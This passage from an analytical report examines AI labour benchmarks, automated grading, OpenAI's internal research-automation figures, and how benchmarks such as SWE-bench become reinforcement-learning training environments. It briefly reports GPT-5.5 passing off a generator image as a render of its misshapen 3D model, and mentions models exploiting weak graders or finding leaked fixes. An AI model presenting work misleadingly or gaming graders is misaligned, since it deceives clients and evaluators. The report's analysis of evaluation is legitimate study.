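Two findings suggest that project length is not a major reason for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, though Brand and Burnham think it is one reason. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but a much lower top score than GDPval. And when the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken people, the models did no worse on the longer ones.

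The type of work is a better explanation. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, which suit language models. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results a reviewer can see or hear, so agents often have to operate design, video or audio software. They also lacked some of the usual tools, such as Photoshop, because the test computers ran Linux. Agents could not do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, while current models can finish some coding work in minutes that would take a person hours.

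Averaging the two scores would be meaningless because each covers a different selection of work, and neither selection represents the whole economy. A funder should ask for results by occupation, since a total can hide that a model is ready for one job and useless for another.

Both tests also leave out much of what surrounds a task at work. The agent receives one complete brief and delivers one result, without asking the client questions or responding to comments. It doesn't have to know a company's policies or work out which of several requests is urgent. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that if agents scored nearly perfectly, people would delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, but most jobs would still continue in a changed form.

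GDPval may have little room left to measure progress. GPT-5.5 scored only two points above GPT-5.4, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored below the standard version. The launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists several tests of professional work but no GDPval score.

### Whether a higher score means more use

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) checks GDPval against business customers' use of its models. For each type of department, it compares how much GPT-5.6 improved on the relevant GDPval tasks with how quickly the department's use of OpenAI's most advanced models grew. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments.

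A correlation of 0.34 means that differences in benchmark improvement account for about 12% of the variation in growth (0.34²). With only 19 departments, the true correlation could plausibly be from slightly below zero to about 0.7. OpenAI concluded that benchmarks may help forecast use but don't capture other factors that influence it.

Use is also an imperfect measure of economic effect. A department might send more requests because the model saves it money, or because the model's first answers need correcting. Even so, few test builders check their scores against anything outside the test. A funder could ask for the same comparison with a better outcome, such as hours worked or money spent on contractors.

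### What happens when an AI model does the grading

Human graders are expensive, so test builders will be tempted to replace them. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the Remote Labor Index with an AI agent that opened the files in the right software, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human graders' rate of 3.3%, then used it to grade two newer models.

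The judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure of 6.25%. It put the rate for Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with the human evaluators' 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

One of GPT-5.5's architecture projects shows how such a judge can go wrong. The brief called for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen 3D model, but submitted an attractive picture from an image generator as though it showed that model. Only someone who opened and examined the 3D file would notice the mismatch. The Center for AI Safety argues that judges struggle with this because they are weak at using the software that the agents they grade use.

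The judge had been accurate on the models its builders used to adjust it. A builder who checks an automated judge only at launch may therefore find that it fails on the next generation of models, when accurate results matter most. A grant should pay for people to regrade a sample of each new model's work. An automated judge may be enough if a funder only wants to know which of two models is better.

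The same caution applies to GDPval. OpenAI found that the benchmark's automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA. As of February 2026, this version used an AI model to compare the work of different AI systems. It included no human work for comparison, so it could rank the systems but not show how often they matched a professional.

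### Measuring AI inside a company's own work

A company can record how often AI completes the tasks its staff hand over, instead of designing a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does this for the company's own AI research. The tasks come from real work, with unfinished code, changing plans and colleagues who need the result. AI research is also a consequential task, because automating it could make every other danger arrive sooner.

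EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

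This variation makes the overall trend harder to interpret. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were writing that code, the overall rate would be 52%. If staff then handed over four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68%, even though the agents had not improved at either. The rate could also fall if staff gave better agents harder work. A rate for a fixed mix of tasks would avoid both problems.

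eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that, in OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so a count of successful tasks alone would have made the agents look much more independent than they were. eWeek also warns that longer hours of agent work may not produce an equal gain in science. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but the researchers also had much more computing power.

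*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents for OpenAI's heaviest users consumed up to $23,000 worth of computing a day. A success rate achieved on that budget may not carry over to an ordinary company.

Outsiders can check very little of this because they cannot rerun OpenAI's private research tasks, and the company itself provides the time estimates and judges the results. Outsiders can, however, test the public models themselves, as METR does. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that skills relevant to AI research are improving quickly but getting harder to measure. Such results can make OpenAI's trend more or less believable, but they cannot confirm the 46%.

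For a better check, a funder could pay independent reviewers to draw a random sample of OpenAI's task records under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewers would judge whether each task succeeded, how long it would have taken a person and how much help the agent received. This would need OpenAI's cooperation but no new test.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist published a call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at the same time as the September figures. Anyone deciding whether to support such rules would want to know how much of the research AI can do alone, but no public benchmark measures that directly.

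### Which results should change a judgment about automation

The Remote Labor Index should carry the most weight for freelance design and media work, as long as people keep grading it. If the automation rate rose from 16% to 60% for well below the usual fee, many clients would have a reason to stop hiring freelancers for such projects. The index would be much weaker evidence about the work of accountants or nurses.

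A high GDPval score is good evidence that AI can produce many of the documents an office needs. It is weaker evidence that AI can replace the people who write them, because somebody defines each task before the agent starts. Brand and Burnham also point out that little is known about how GDPval's graders work, including whether they judge as a paying customer would or go by appearance.

OpenAI's internal figures would matter most for a judgment about automated AI research if an outsider could verify them. Until then, the rise since March is a reason to investigate but a weak basis for a rule that depends on an exact percentage.

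SWE-bench Verified falls well short of testing a whole task, because a repair can pass its grader and still be unacceptable to maintainers. The Remote Labor Index would have the same defect if an automated judge graded its projects, even though they take 29 hours. APEX-Agents has this defect to some degree, because an answer can meet a checklist by containing the right facts even if a client couldn't use it.

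For paid work, whole tasks are more informative only if the grader examines the result that matters. METR learned more from SWE-bench Verified by asking maintainers to read the code, without making the tasks longer or more realistic. A funder with a limited budget may learn more by paying experts to regrade the output of an existing benchmark than by commissioning new, longer tasks with an automatic grader.

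## Checking whether a test could be used for training

The choice of grader affects whether developers can train on a test, as well as what people learn from its results. A maintainer who spends an hour on each code change cannot score the thousands of attempts that reinforcement learning needs, but a program that runs the project's own checks can. A funder has to know how training uses a task to judge whether developers could train on a proposed test.

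### How a model learns from one task

One well-documented method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used it to train R1, a model that has been "quite influential" among AI researchers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It works as follows:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
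2. A grader scores each attempt, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
4. The program adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment.

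An attempt's advantage is (r − average) / standard deviation, where r is its score. Suppose one attempt in 64 succeeds. The average is about 0.016 and the standard deviation about 0.124, so the success has an advantage of +7.9 and each failure −0.13. Training pushes the model strongly towards whatever it did in the successful attempt, although nobody has shown it a correct solution.

If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the task, even though the developer has paid for 64 attempts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses far more attempts per task than other methods because it compares each attempt only with the rest of its group.

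A task with a pass rate of p has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of producing at least one success in n attempts:

| Pass rate | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 12% |

*DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system that discards uninformative tasks, those on which every attempt gets the same result, and draws new ones until it has enough to train on. The number of tasks the model always solved kept rising during training, so developers use up their tasks and need harder ones.

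Training on a test with a very low pass rate is possible but takes many attempts. At 0.1%, a developer would need about 1,300 attempts for the same 73% chance of a success. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) proposes giving hard tasks extra attempts instead of discarding those tasks. Learning from rare successes can also be slow. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) calculates that on hard tasks, DAPO's discarding rule strengthens the push away from wrong answers more than the push towards right ones.

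GPT-5.6 Sol always failed Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so pass-or-fail scoring would have produced no differences in score for GRPO to use in training either model.

But partial credit would let the model learn from a task it has never completed. Suppose four attempts at a 32-step network reach steps 10, 16, 16 and 22. All four fail, but if the score is the number of steps reached, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. A funder should therefore check how a test scores failed attempts before being reassured by a pass rate of zero.

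### What buyers look for

The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a grader that is hard to cheat more consistently than they wanted anything else. A model might look up the solution online or find the repaired code in a later version of the same project. GRPO treats such a trick the same as a real solution with the same score, so if the only "success" in 64 attempts is a trick, the trick gets the +7.9 advantage. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader secure.

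DeepSeek had a similar problem with questions that have no checkable answer, such as requests for creative writing. It used AI models to score the responses, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that longer training against these graders could lead the model to exploit their weaknesses.

Buyers also want tasks of the right difficulty. Several interviewees asked for a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that no model solves may be broken, so they distrust it unless a second person has solved it without seeing the answer. A careful test builder would make the same check. That means some of the work that makes a test trustworthy also makes it easier to train on.

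One interviewee would stop using a task once the pass rate reached about 70%. Such a task still produces failures to compare with successes, so the interviewee presumably thinks harder tasks are a better use of the attempts.

A collection of tasks is more useful for training if its difficulty rises smoothly. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks the model never solves with tasks it solves 5% or 30% of the time. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it begins to solve some of the hardest ones. This depends on the tasks sharing skills, which is why another interviewee wanted related tasks. A few hundred similar software repairs may be better training material than the same number of unrelated puzzles.

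Few people are good at making such tasks. A researcher told Barber and Denain that the best people for the job are probably those "who create benchmarks that actually get used". So a grant for a good benchmark may also train people whom developers would like to hire.

### What the tasks cost

Prices give a funder a rough idea of how much a developer would save by copying a test. Most come from Barber and Denain's interviews:

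| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 |
| A copy of an ordinary website for agents to practise on | About $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract with a developer | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 companies that sell environments. They report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites, which it can reuse for later models.

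Estimates of the total market vary widely. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* put Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year, with three- to fivefold growth expected into 2026. Fivefold growth from $50 million, for example, would reach only $250 million. Wing VC is not a neutral source, because it invests in this market. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) names it among the backers of a company whose environments both train and test agents.

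At $200 to $2,000 per task, a developer could replace a 500-task benchmark for $100,000 to $1 million. Replacing a 20-task benchmark would cost $4,000 to $40,000, or $400,000 at the highest price anyone mentioned. These sums are small for companies like OpenAI, whose 2026 computing budget for research and development is about $19 billion by Barber and Denain's estimate. If similar tasks are already on sale, publishing another set probably speeds up a leading developer very little.

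This estimate has two weaknesses. Market prices can't show the value of a kind of task that nobody sells yet, because the idea and the grader may be worth far more than the tasks. Developers may also copy how the tasks were made and produce thousands more. A funder should therefore ask what a developer could learn from the test's design, as well as how much money it would save by taking the tasks.

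Free tasks would also help smaller developers more than large ones. A contract costing hundreds of thousands of dollars matters little to OpenAI, but a university or a new company might not be able to afford it.

### How the 2023 criteria affect training

Most of the qualities that Open Philanthropy was willing to give up in 2023 are ones that training needs:

| Quality of a test | In the 2023 call | For reinforcement learning |
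|---|---|---|
| Cheap to run | Could be given up | Needed, because each task takes many attempts |
| Cheap and objective to score | Could be given up | Needed, because every attempt needs a score |
| Many tasks | Could be given up | Needed, because a model soon masters a small set |
| Same outcome on every run | Could be given up | Unhelpful, because attempts have to differ |
| Continuous scale | Priority | Wanted, because it separates better failures from worse ones |
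| Close to real work | Priority | Wanted, if the developer hopes to sell the model for that work |
| Consequential | Priority | Wanted for the same reason, but such tasks may be too hard or slow at first |

Running costs alone can make a test impractical for training. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168 per run, and at that price a group of 64 attempts would cost about $10,750. By comparison, Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during reinforcement learning. A developer would probably pay less to run its own model, but it would also need many tasks. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned by reinforcement learning alone, on about 5.3 million attempts (10,400 steps of 512).

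Human grading is an even greater obstacle. If an expert needs an hour to judge each attempt, scoring 64 attempts at one task takes eight working days.

The continuous scale has the opposite effect. The call suggested partial credit and a series of increasingly difficult tasks, both of which help a model learn from tasks it cannot yet complete. It also suggested tasks with no obvious maximum score, such as improving the performance of a small AI model. Even when the model is very good, attempts at these tasks nearly always get different scores, which GRPO needs for training. Improving AI models is also part of AI research, where acceleration would matter most.

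A funder can get gradual scores without giving developers a ready-made training signal. The call's other suggestions included having experts rate from 0 to 100 how close an attempt came to success, which is affordable for ten attempts but not for millions. If a program scores the intermediate steps instead, the test builder can keep that program private and publish only the results.

Three qualities matter most in making a test usable for training: cheap attempts, automatic scoring and a large supply of tasks. None of them depends directly on whether the test covers a whole job. Whole tasks are often harder to train on because they tend to take longer and need human judgement, although a program can grade some of them, such as tasks on a simulated network. A funder will therefore learn more about whether a test could be used for training from the cost of an attempt, the type of grader and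 the number of tasks than from whether the proposal calls the test "end-to-end".

### Obstacles that may not last

GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy for less than half the median cost of GPT-6 Astra's runs. If costs keep falling at this rate, a test that is too expensive for training this year may be affordable next year. A pass rate near zero can also rise to 2%, which is high enough for a model to learn from the test, when a developer trains its next model on something else.

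Automatic grading can replace human grading, too. Kourabi and Patel describe contractors who write detailed lists of criteria for scoring work in their own professions. An AI model can then apply the list to any number of attempts. A funder who pays for human graders but publishes their full scoring guide has supplied much of what is needed to automate the grading.

An automatic replacement may still be a poor training signal. A model trained against a judge as lenient as the one the Center for AI Safety tried on the Remote Labor Index could get better at producing attractive files that no client would accept. The developer would then gain less from the training, but a better judge would remove that limit.

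Laboratory work is harder to use for training than coding. According to Kourabi and Patel, one biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, whereas a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little money. At $500 per experiment, 64 attempts would cost $32,000. But companies are trying to reduce this cost. Periodic Labs is building a large laboratory to supply scores from physical experiments, and tests ideas in simulations first. Developers can also divide a long experiment into parts and score each one separately, so the model gets feedback sooner.

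These efforts involve experiments that a machine can run, while the Active Site trial measured how much AI helped inexperienced people. A robot laboratory could help a developer train a model to design better experiments, but it would not reproduce a beginner's mistakes.

### Exam questions and short problems as early targets

The early history of this kind of training fits the claim that component-skill tests are better training targets. Barber and Denain trace the recent wave to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. In programming contests, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors, up from GPT-4o's 11th. o1's results improved consistently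 with more reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek has published more detail about its training tasks. R1's reasoning tasks included:

- 26,000 mathematics questions
- 17,000 programming contest problems
- 8,000 repairs to real software
- 22,000 multiple-choice science questions
- 15,000 logic problems

Nearly all of these questions test one ability in isolation, and a program can check every answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. A proof is no closer to a complete job than the other questions, so the decision depended on how easily answers could be checked.

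About 31% of the science questions, or nearly 7,000, were on biology. Developers already know how to train on multiple-choice questions, so anyone funding a new multiple-choice exam on dangerous biology should keep most of its questions private.

Training on such tasks raised scores on the same kinds of test. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The earlier DeepSeekMath experiment trained a model on about 144,000 questions related to two English-language mathematics benchmarks. Its score on the easier benchmark rose from 82.9% to 88.2%, and on the harder one from 46.8% to 51.7%. It also gained four to six percentage points on two Chinese benchmarks that were not part of this training.

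The benefit to other kinds of work is less clear. o1 outscored GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects on a broad exam, but people did not prefer an early version of it for some writing and language tasks. R1-Zero remained limited at writing and answering open-ended questions. According to Nature Asia's summary of the R1 research, even the full model had not yet improved much on some software engineering tasks.

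A founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create, but that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities. Another interviewee thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. These are only two opinions, and at least one comes from someone who sells environments, but they are consistent with the limits of R1.

How easily developers can make similar tasks themselves matters as much as transfer. If developers can make thousands of mathematics problems, a charity that publishes a few hundred more helps them very little. A component-skill test is a greater concern when it measures a valuable ability for which developers have few tasks and no reliable grader.

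### Growing demand for complete tasks

Developers used to want mainly short problems, but now they also want longer tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that the future is agents doing "full end-to-end tasks" that span several websites and end with submitting a result. Another described coding environments that now include the tools programmers use to discuss and track their work, as well as the code. Interviewees also expected rapid growth in training tasks based on office work, such as filing expenses and updating customer records.

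Prices in China also support this. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that a single record of real user behaviour can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, while a record of a complete, complex job that uses several tools can fetch about 10,000 yuan. The higher price shows that some buyers think complete jobs are worth the extra money. It does not prove that they are better value for training, because they also cost more to record.

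The argument about acceleration therefore describes training in 2024 better than training in 2026. Short problems suited early training because developers could grade them cheaply, but developers are now paying to make longer tasks gradable too. A funder who commissions a realistic office test with an automatic grader may be producing something developers want to buy for training.

### Learning from a single success

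A test that is unsuitable for reinforcement learning can still provide successful attempts for supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning doesn't require comparing several attempts, and a person can pick good examples even if no reliable automatic grader exists. Barber and Denain found that it is most practical when good attempts are easy to obtain but good graders are not. One founder said that developers who trail the leaders tend to prefer it because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

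DeepSeek used both methods. After an initial round of reinforcement learning, it had the model answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers. This produced about 600,000 examples for the next round of training.

A high price per attempt makes a test harder to use for training, but less so if the model learns by imitation. Nobody could afford millions of attempts at a task that costs thousands of dollars to run, but a model could learn something by imitating ten successful ones. An expert's complete solution might be useful in the same way, even if no model has ever finished the task.

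A funder should therefore protect records of successful attempts as carefully as the answer key. Christiano's case for openness depends on people learning what agents can do, and they can learn most of that from a success rate and a description of the main failures. Outside reviewers who need to check the result can read the full records under a confidentiality agreement.

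## How SWE-bench became a source of training environments

Leading developers rarely publish the tasks they train on, so outsiders can seldom trace how a particular test influenced training. Software repair is an exception, because university groups and a few companies have released their training tasks and explained how they made them. Many of these groups adapted a method that other researchers had devised for the SWE-bench test.

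### How a repaired fault becomes a test task

Programmers who share code on the website GitHub leave a detailed record of their work. A user reports a fault or requests a feature by opening an issue. Someone proposes a change to the code in a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Careful programmers also add an automatic test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, so that nobody can reintroduce the fault unnoticed.

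Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned this record into a benchmark in three stages:

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects.
2. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests.
3. They ran the tests before and after each repair, and discarded a task if the code would not run or if no test went from failing to passing.

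This left 2,294 tasks, or about one for every 39 pull requests. In each task, the issue serves as the assignment, the old code as the setting and the tests as the grader. The human repair shows that a solution exists. Programmers had already produced all of this for their own reasons, so the researchers did not have to write any tasks. AISI, by contrast, spent five months on Zero Energy.

Jimenez and colleagues pointed out that their process would work for any Python project on GitHub with little human effort. They saw this as useful for testing, because testers could keep adding issues that arose after a model's training. The process is just as useful to a developer who needs thousands of training tasks with graders.

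The researchers also wanted models to improve. They described progress on SWE-bench as a step towards more practical and autonomous models, and released training data along with the test. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved less than 2% of the tasks.

### Three ways to train on a benchmark

SWE-bench's tasks and graders are public, so a developer could train on them. That would make the developer's own SWE-bench score meaningless, and 2,294 tasks are few for reinforcement learning. Test builders can prevent such training by keeping their tasks private.

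Another way is to use the training set from the benchmark's builders, Jimenez and colleagues. It contains 19,000 issues and repairs from 37 projects that do not appear in the test. To collect so many, they dropped the requirement that a repair include tests. They then fine-tuned an open model to reproduce the human repairs, but it solved only 0.7% of SWE-bench. Without tests and working copies of the code, a model could not try its own repairs and see whether they worked.

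In the third way, which has mattered most, a developer applies SWE-bench's method to other projects and trains on the resulting tasks. Keeping the test tasks private doesn't prevent this, because the developer doesn't need them. Even if Jimenez and colleagues had kept all 2,294 tasks secret, anyone who read their description of the method could have made more.

### SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) closely followed SWE-bench's method. The researchers ran SWE-bench's extraction program on 358 Python projects and obtained 64,689 candidate tasks. The hard part was getting the old code to run, because each version depends on particular versions of other software. The researchers did this partly by hand for 11 projects, which took about 200 hours. They then used SWE-bench's checking program to confirm that the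 human-written fixes worked, and released the resulting 2,438 tasks in December 2024.

The researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks, and used the tests to pick out 491 successful attempts. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to imitate those attempts. The largest version's score rose from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 3.0% to 15.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks. None of the 11 projects used for training appears in SWE-bench, so the model did not gain by memorising repairs to the projects it was tested on. Training on more attempts kept raising the score, and the researchers thought they were limited by computing power rather than by the number of tasks.

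SWE-bench's method works only if somebody has written both an issue and a test, and many code changes lack one or the other. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) removed this limit on the supply of tasks by starting from any suitable change in a project's history. If the change had no test, the researchers generated one automatically. An AI model then wrote the issue, using the failing test to describe the fault. By April 2025, Jain and colleagues had 8,135 tasks. Removing every project that also appears in SWE-bench left 4,578 tasks from 10 projects for training.

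Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on 3,321 successful attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 34.4%. When the model made 26 attempts at each task and an automatic method chose the best, the score reached 51%.

Jain and colleagues trained on nearly seven times as many attempts as SWE-Gym did, so the larger gain does not mean that R2E-Gym's tasks were better. In a fairer comparison, a model trained on 400 attempts at tasks with human-written issues scored 28.0%, and one trained on 400 attempts at tasks with AI-written issues scored 27.8%. The AI-written issues worked about as well for training, so developers no longer needed to wait for users to report faults.

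In both projects, a weaker model learned by imitating stronger ones. The R2E-Gym model scored 34.4%, far below the 62.3% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored. When Pan and colleagues added their model's own successful attempts to the training data, its score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. These experiments are good evidence that the environments helped university groups and could help smaller developers catch up, but not that they advanced the best models.

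### From thousands of tasks to a hundred thousand

Several of SWE-bench's creators then found a much cheaper method. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) got each project's current code running and then introduced bugs into it. They had AI models rewrite parts of the code, made random changes automatically, combined several bugs and reversed past fixes. Any change that made a passing test fail could become a task. They produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects outside SWE-bench, for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work.

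The SWE-smith tasks cost less than three cents each, although that price includes written issues for only about 10,000 of them. Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted at least $200 for a commercial task, but commercial tasks may be harder and more carefully checked, so the prices are not directly comparable. The SWE-smith tasks were still good enough to train a Qwen model to score 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified by imitating 5,016 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at them.

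Other groups stayed closer to SWE-bench's original method and automated the laborious parts. *SWE-Dev* (2025) describes using that method with minor changes to extract 88,000 candidate tasks, of which 38,000 went into a training set.

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of tasks built at the company Nebius specifically for reinforcement learning. An agent works out how to install each project and run its tests, and three AI judges reject issues that are too vague. The system also runs each task three times and discards any whose tests give inconsistent results. It has produced 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. Nebius released over 120,000 more tasks with installation instructions, but users have to build the environments for these themselves.

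The largest collection, Scale-SWE, has 100,000 tasks. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), which introduces the collection, calls it a benchmark but also presents the tasks as training data.

*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed costs. Building OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 environments, took about two weeks on 64 computers and cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment. But many tasks were either too easy or impossible. Some issues gave away the solution, and one asked for a check of a full identifier when the test required only its first seven characters.

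To find useful tasks, Fu and colleagues had GLM-4.7, a strong open model, attempt each one four times. They kept successful attempts only from tasks that the model solved once or twice. They also excluded attempts that used a command for downloading newer code, which might already contain the repair. The selection cost another $576,000 and left about 9,000 tasks, so each useful task cost about $163 in total, close to the bottom of the commercial range. A developer who copies a recipe therefore still has to pay to find tasks of the right difficulty, which can cost more than half as much as making them.

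| Collection | Released | Tasks | Projects | How researchers made the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2,294 | 12 | From real issues and repairs, for testing |
| SWE-Gym | December 2024 | 2,438 | 11 | From real issues and repairs |
| R2E-Gym, without SWE-bench projects | April 2025 | 4,578 | 10 | From real changes, with AI-written issues |
| SWE-smith | April 2025 | 50,137 | 128 | By adding faults to working code |
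| Scale-SWE | February 2026 | 100,000 | 5,200 | From real repairs, using agents |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 2026 | 32,079 | 3,617 | From real issues and repairs, using agents |
| OpenSWE | 2026 | 45,320 | 12,800 | From real issues and repairs, using agents |

In 2024, the main obstacle to building training environments was the human labour required. Coding agents now do most of that work, so models that learned to repair software help build the environments used to train later models.

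Models of two sizes trained on OpenSWE scored 62.4% and 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Fu and colleagues describe removing only that test's own tasks from the training data, whereas SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith excluded all of SWE-bench's projects. If OpenSWE contains other repairs to those projects, some of the gain from training could come from familiarity with their code.

### How Nvidia used the tasks

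*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the chip company Nvidia released in March 2026. Nvidia used SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym at two stages of the model's training.

Nvidia first trained the model to imitate other agents' attempts at tasks from these two collections and from the first version of SWE-rebench. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, the model attempted SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym tasks itself. At each training step it made 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks, with up to 200 turns per attempt, and the tests determined which attempts succeeded. Nvidia had already run an earlier version of the model on every task 16 times to judge its difficulty. It removed the tasks that version always solved and nine-tenths of those it never solved, because GRPO provides no training signal when all attempts at a task get the same score.

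Imitation seems to have contributed more than reinforcement learning. The model scored 49.8% on SWE-bench Verified before its reinforcement learning on software began, and the released version scored 50.2%. In a preliminary experiment, imitating agents' attempts was enough to reach 48.9%.

Nvidia also trained on component skills, using 389,000 examples of finding faulty code, repairing it or writing tests, alongside 125,000 examples of agents working through whole repairs. In the preliminary experiment, the score rose from 48.9% to 49.9% when Nvidia added the component skills. It later rose from 49.8% to 50.8% after reinforcement learning on the repair step alone. Developers can train on both kinds of task, but these results don't show which is better for training, because a one-point difference on a 500-task benchmark could easily be due to chance.

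The phone maker vivo also made its own collection. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted faults in 77 projects and kept 60,000 of about 140,000 candidate tasks. They raised the share of usable faults from 35% to 51% by first identifying which code the tests covered.

These are documented cases of companies training on tasks like SWE-bench's, but neither company makes the most capable models. Barber and Denain's interviews suggest that leading developers also want such environments. Outsiders can't tell how much SWE-bench influenced those developers, or whether they would have made similar tasks anyway.

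### The grants to Berkeley, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon

Open Philanthropy's 2023 call was for tests, but one of its grants appears to have supported training environments too. Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $739,866 for Koushik Sen and his team to develop a software engineering benchmark with their Repository2Environment framework. Sen also co-wrote R2E-Gym, which credits "the R2E OpenPhilanthropy grant" in its acknowledgements.

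The funder, the researcher and the framework's name all match, so this is very probably the same grant, though neither document confirms it. The acknowledgements give no amount, and they list other sponsors, including the US National Science Foundation. Open Philanthropy was therefore not R2E-Gym's only funder, and the $739,866 cannot be treated as the project's budget. If the grants are the same, money from a safety funder helped produce tasks on which Nvidia was training a model within a year.

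This could happen without anyone misusing the money, because software that turns a code repository into a working environment with a grader is useful for both testing and training. A funder who wants only a test would have to address training use in the grant agreement, for example by limiting who may receive the environments and the software that generates them.

Two more grants under the same call went to researchers close to this work, but the evidence linking these grants to training tasks is weaker. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a benchmark of agents doing software engineering, a project led by SWE-bench co-author Karthik Narasimhan. The grant cannot have paid for the original SWE-bench, which came out before the call.

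Open Philanthropy also gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based work by software engineers, managers and accountants. The benchmark's leader, Graham Neubig, is a co-author of SWE-Gym, but SWE-Gym's acknowledgements credit the computing company Modal Labs and the US defence research agency DARPA, and do not mention Open Philanthropy. The three grants total $2.3 million, about 9% of the programme.

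In July 2024, a critic complained on an online forum that recipients of the Princeton and Carnegie Mellon grants were themselves developing agents. Neubig had co-founded a company that was building OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent since renamed OpenHands. The critic noted that a speaker at the call's launch webinar had addressed this concern, saying that making a benchmark would take some work on agents but that most of the effort should go into measurement.

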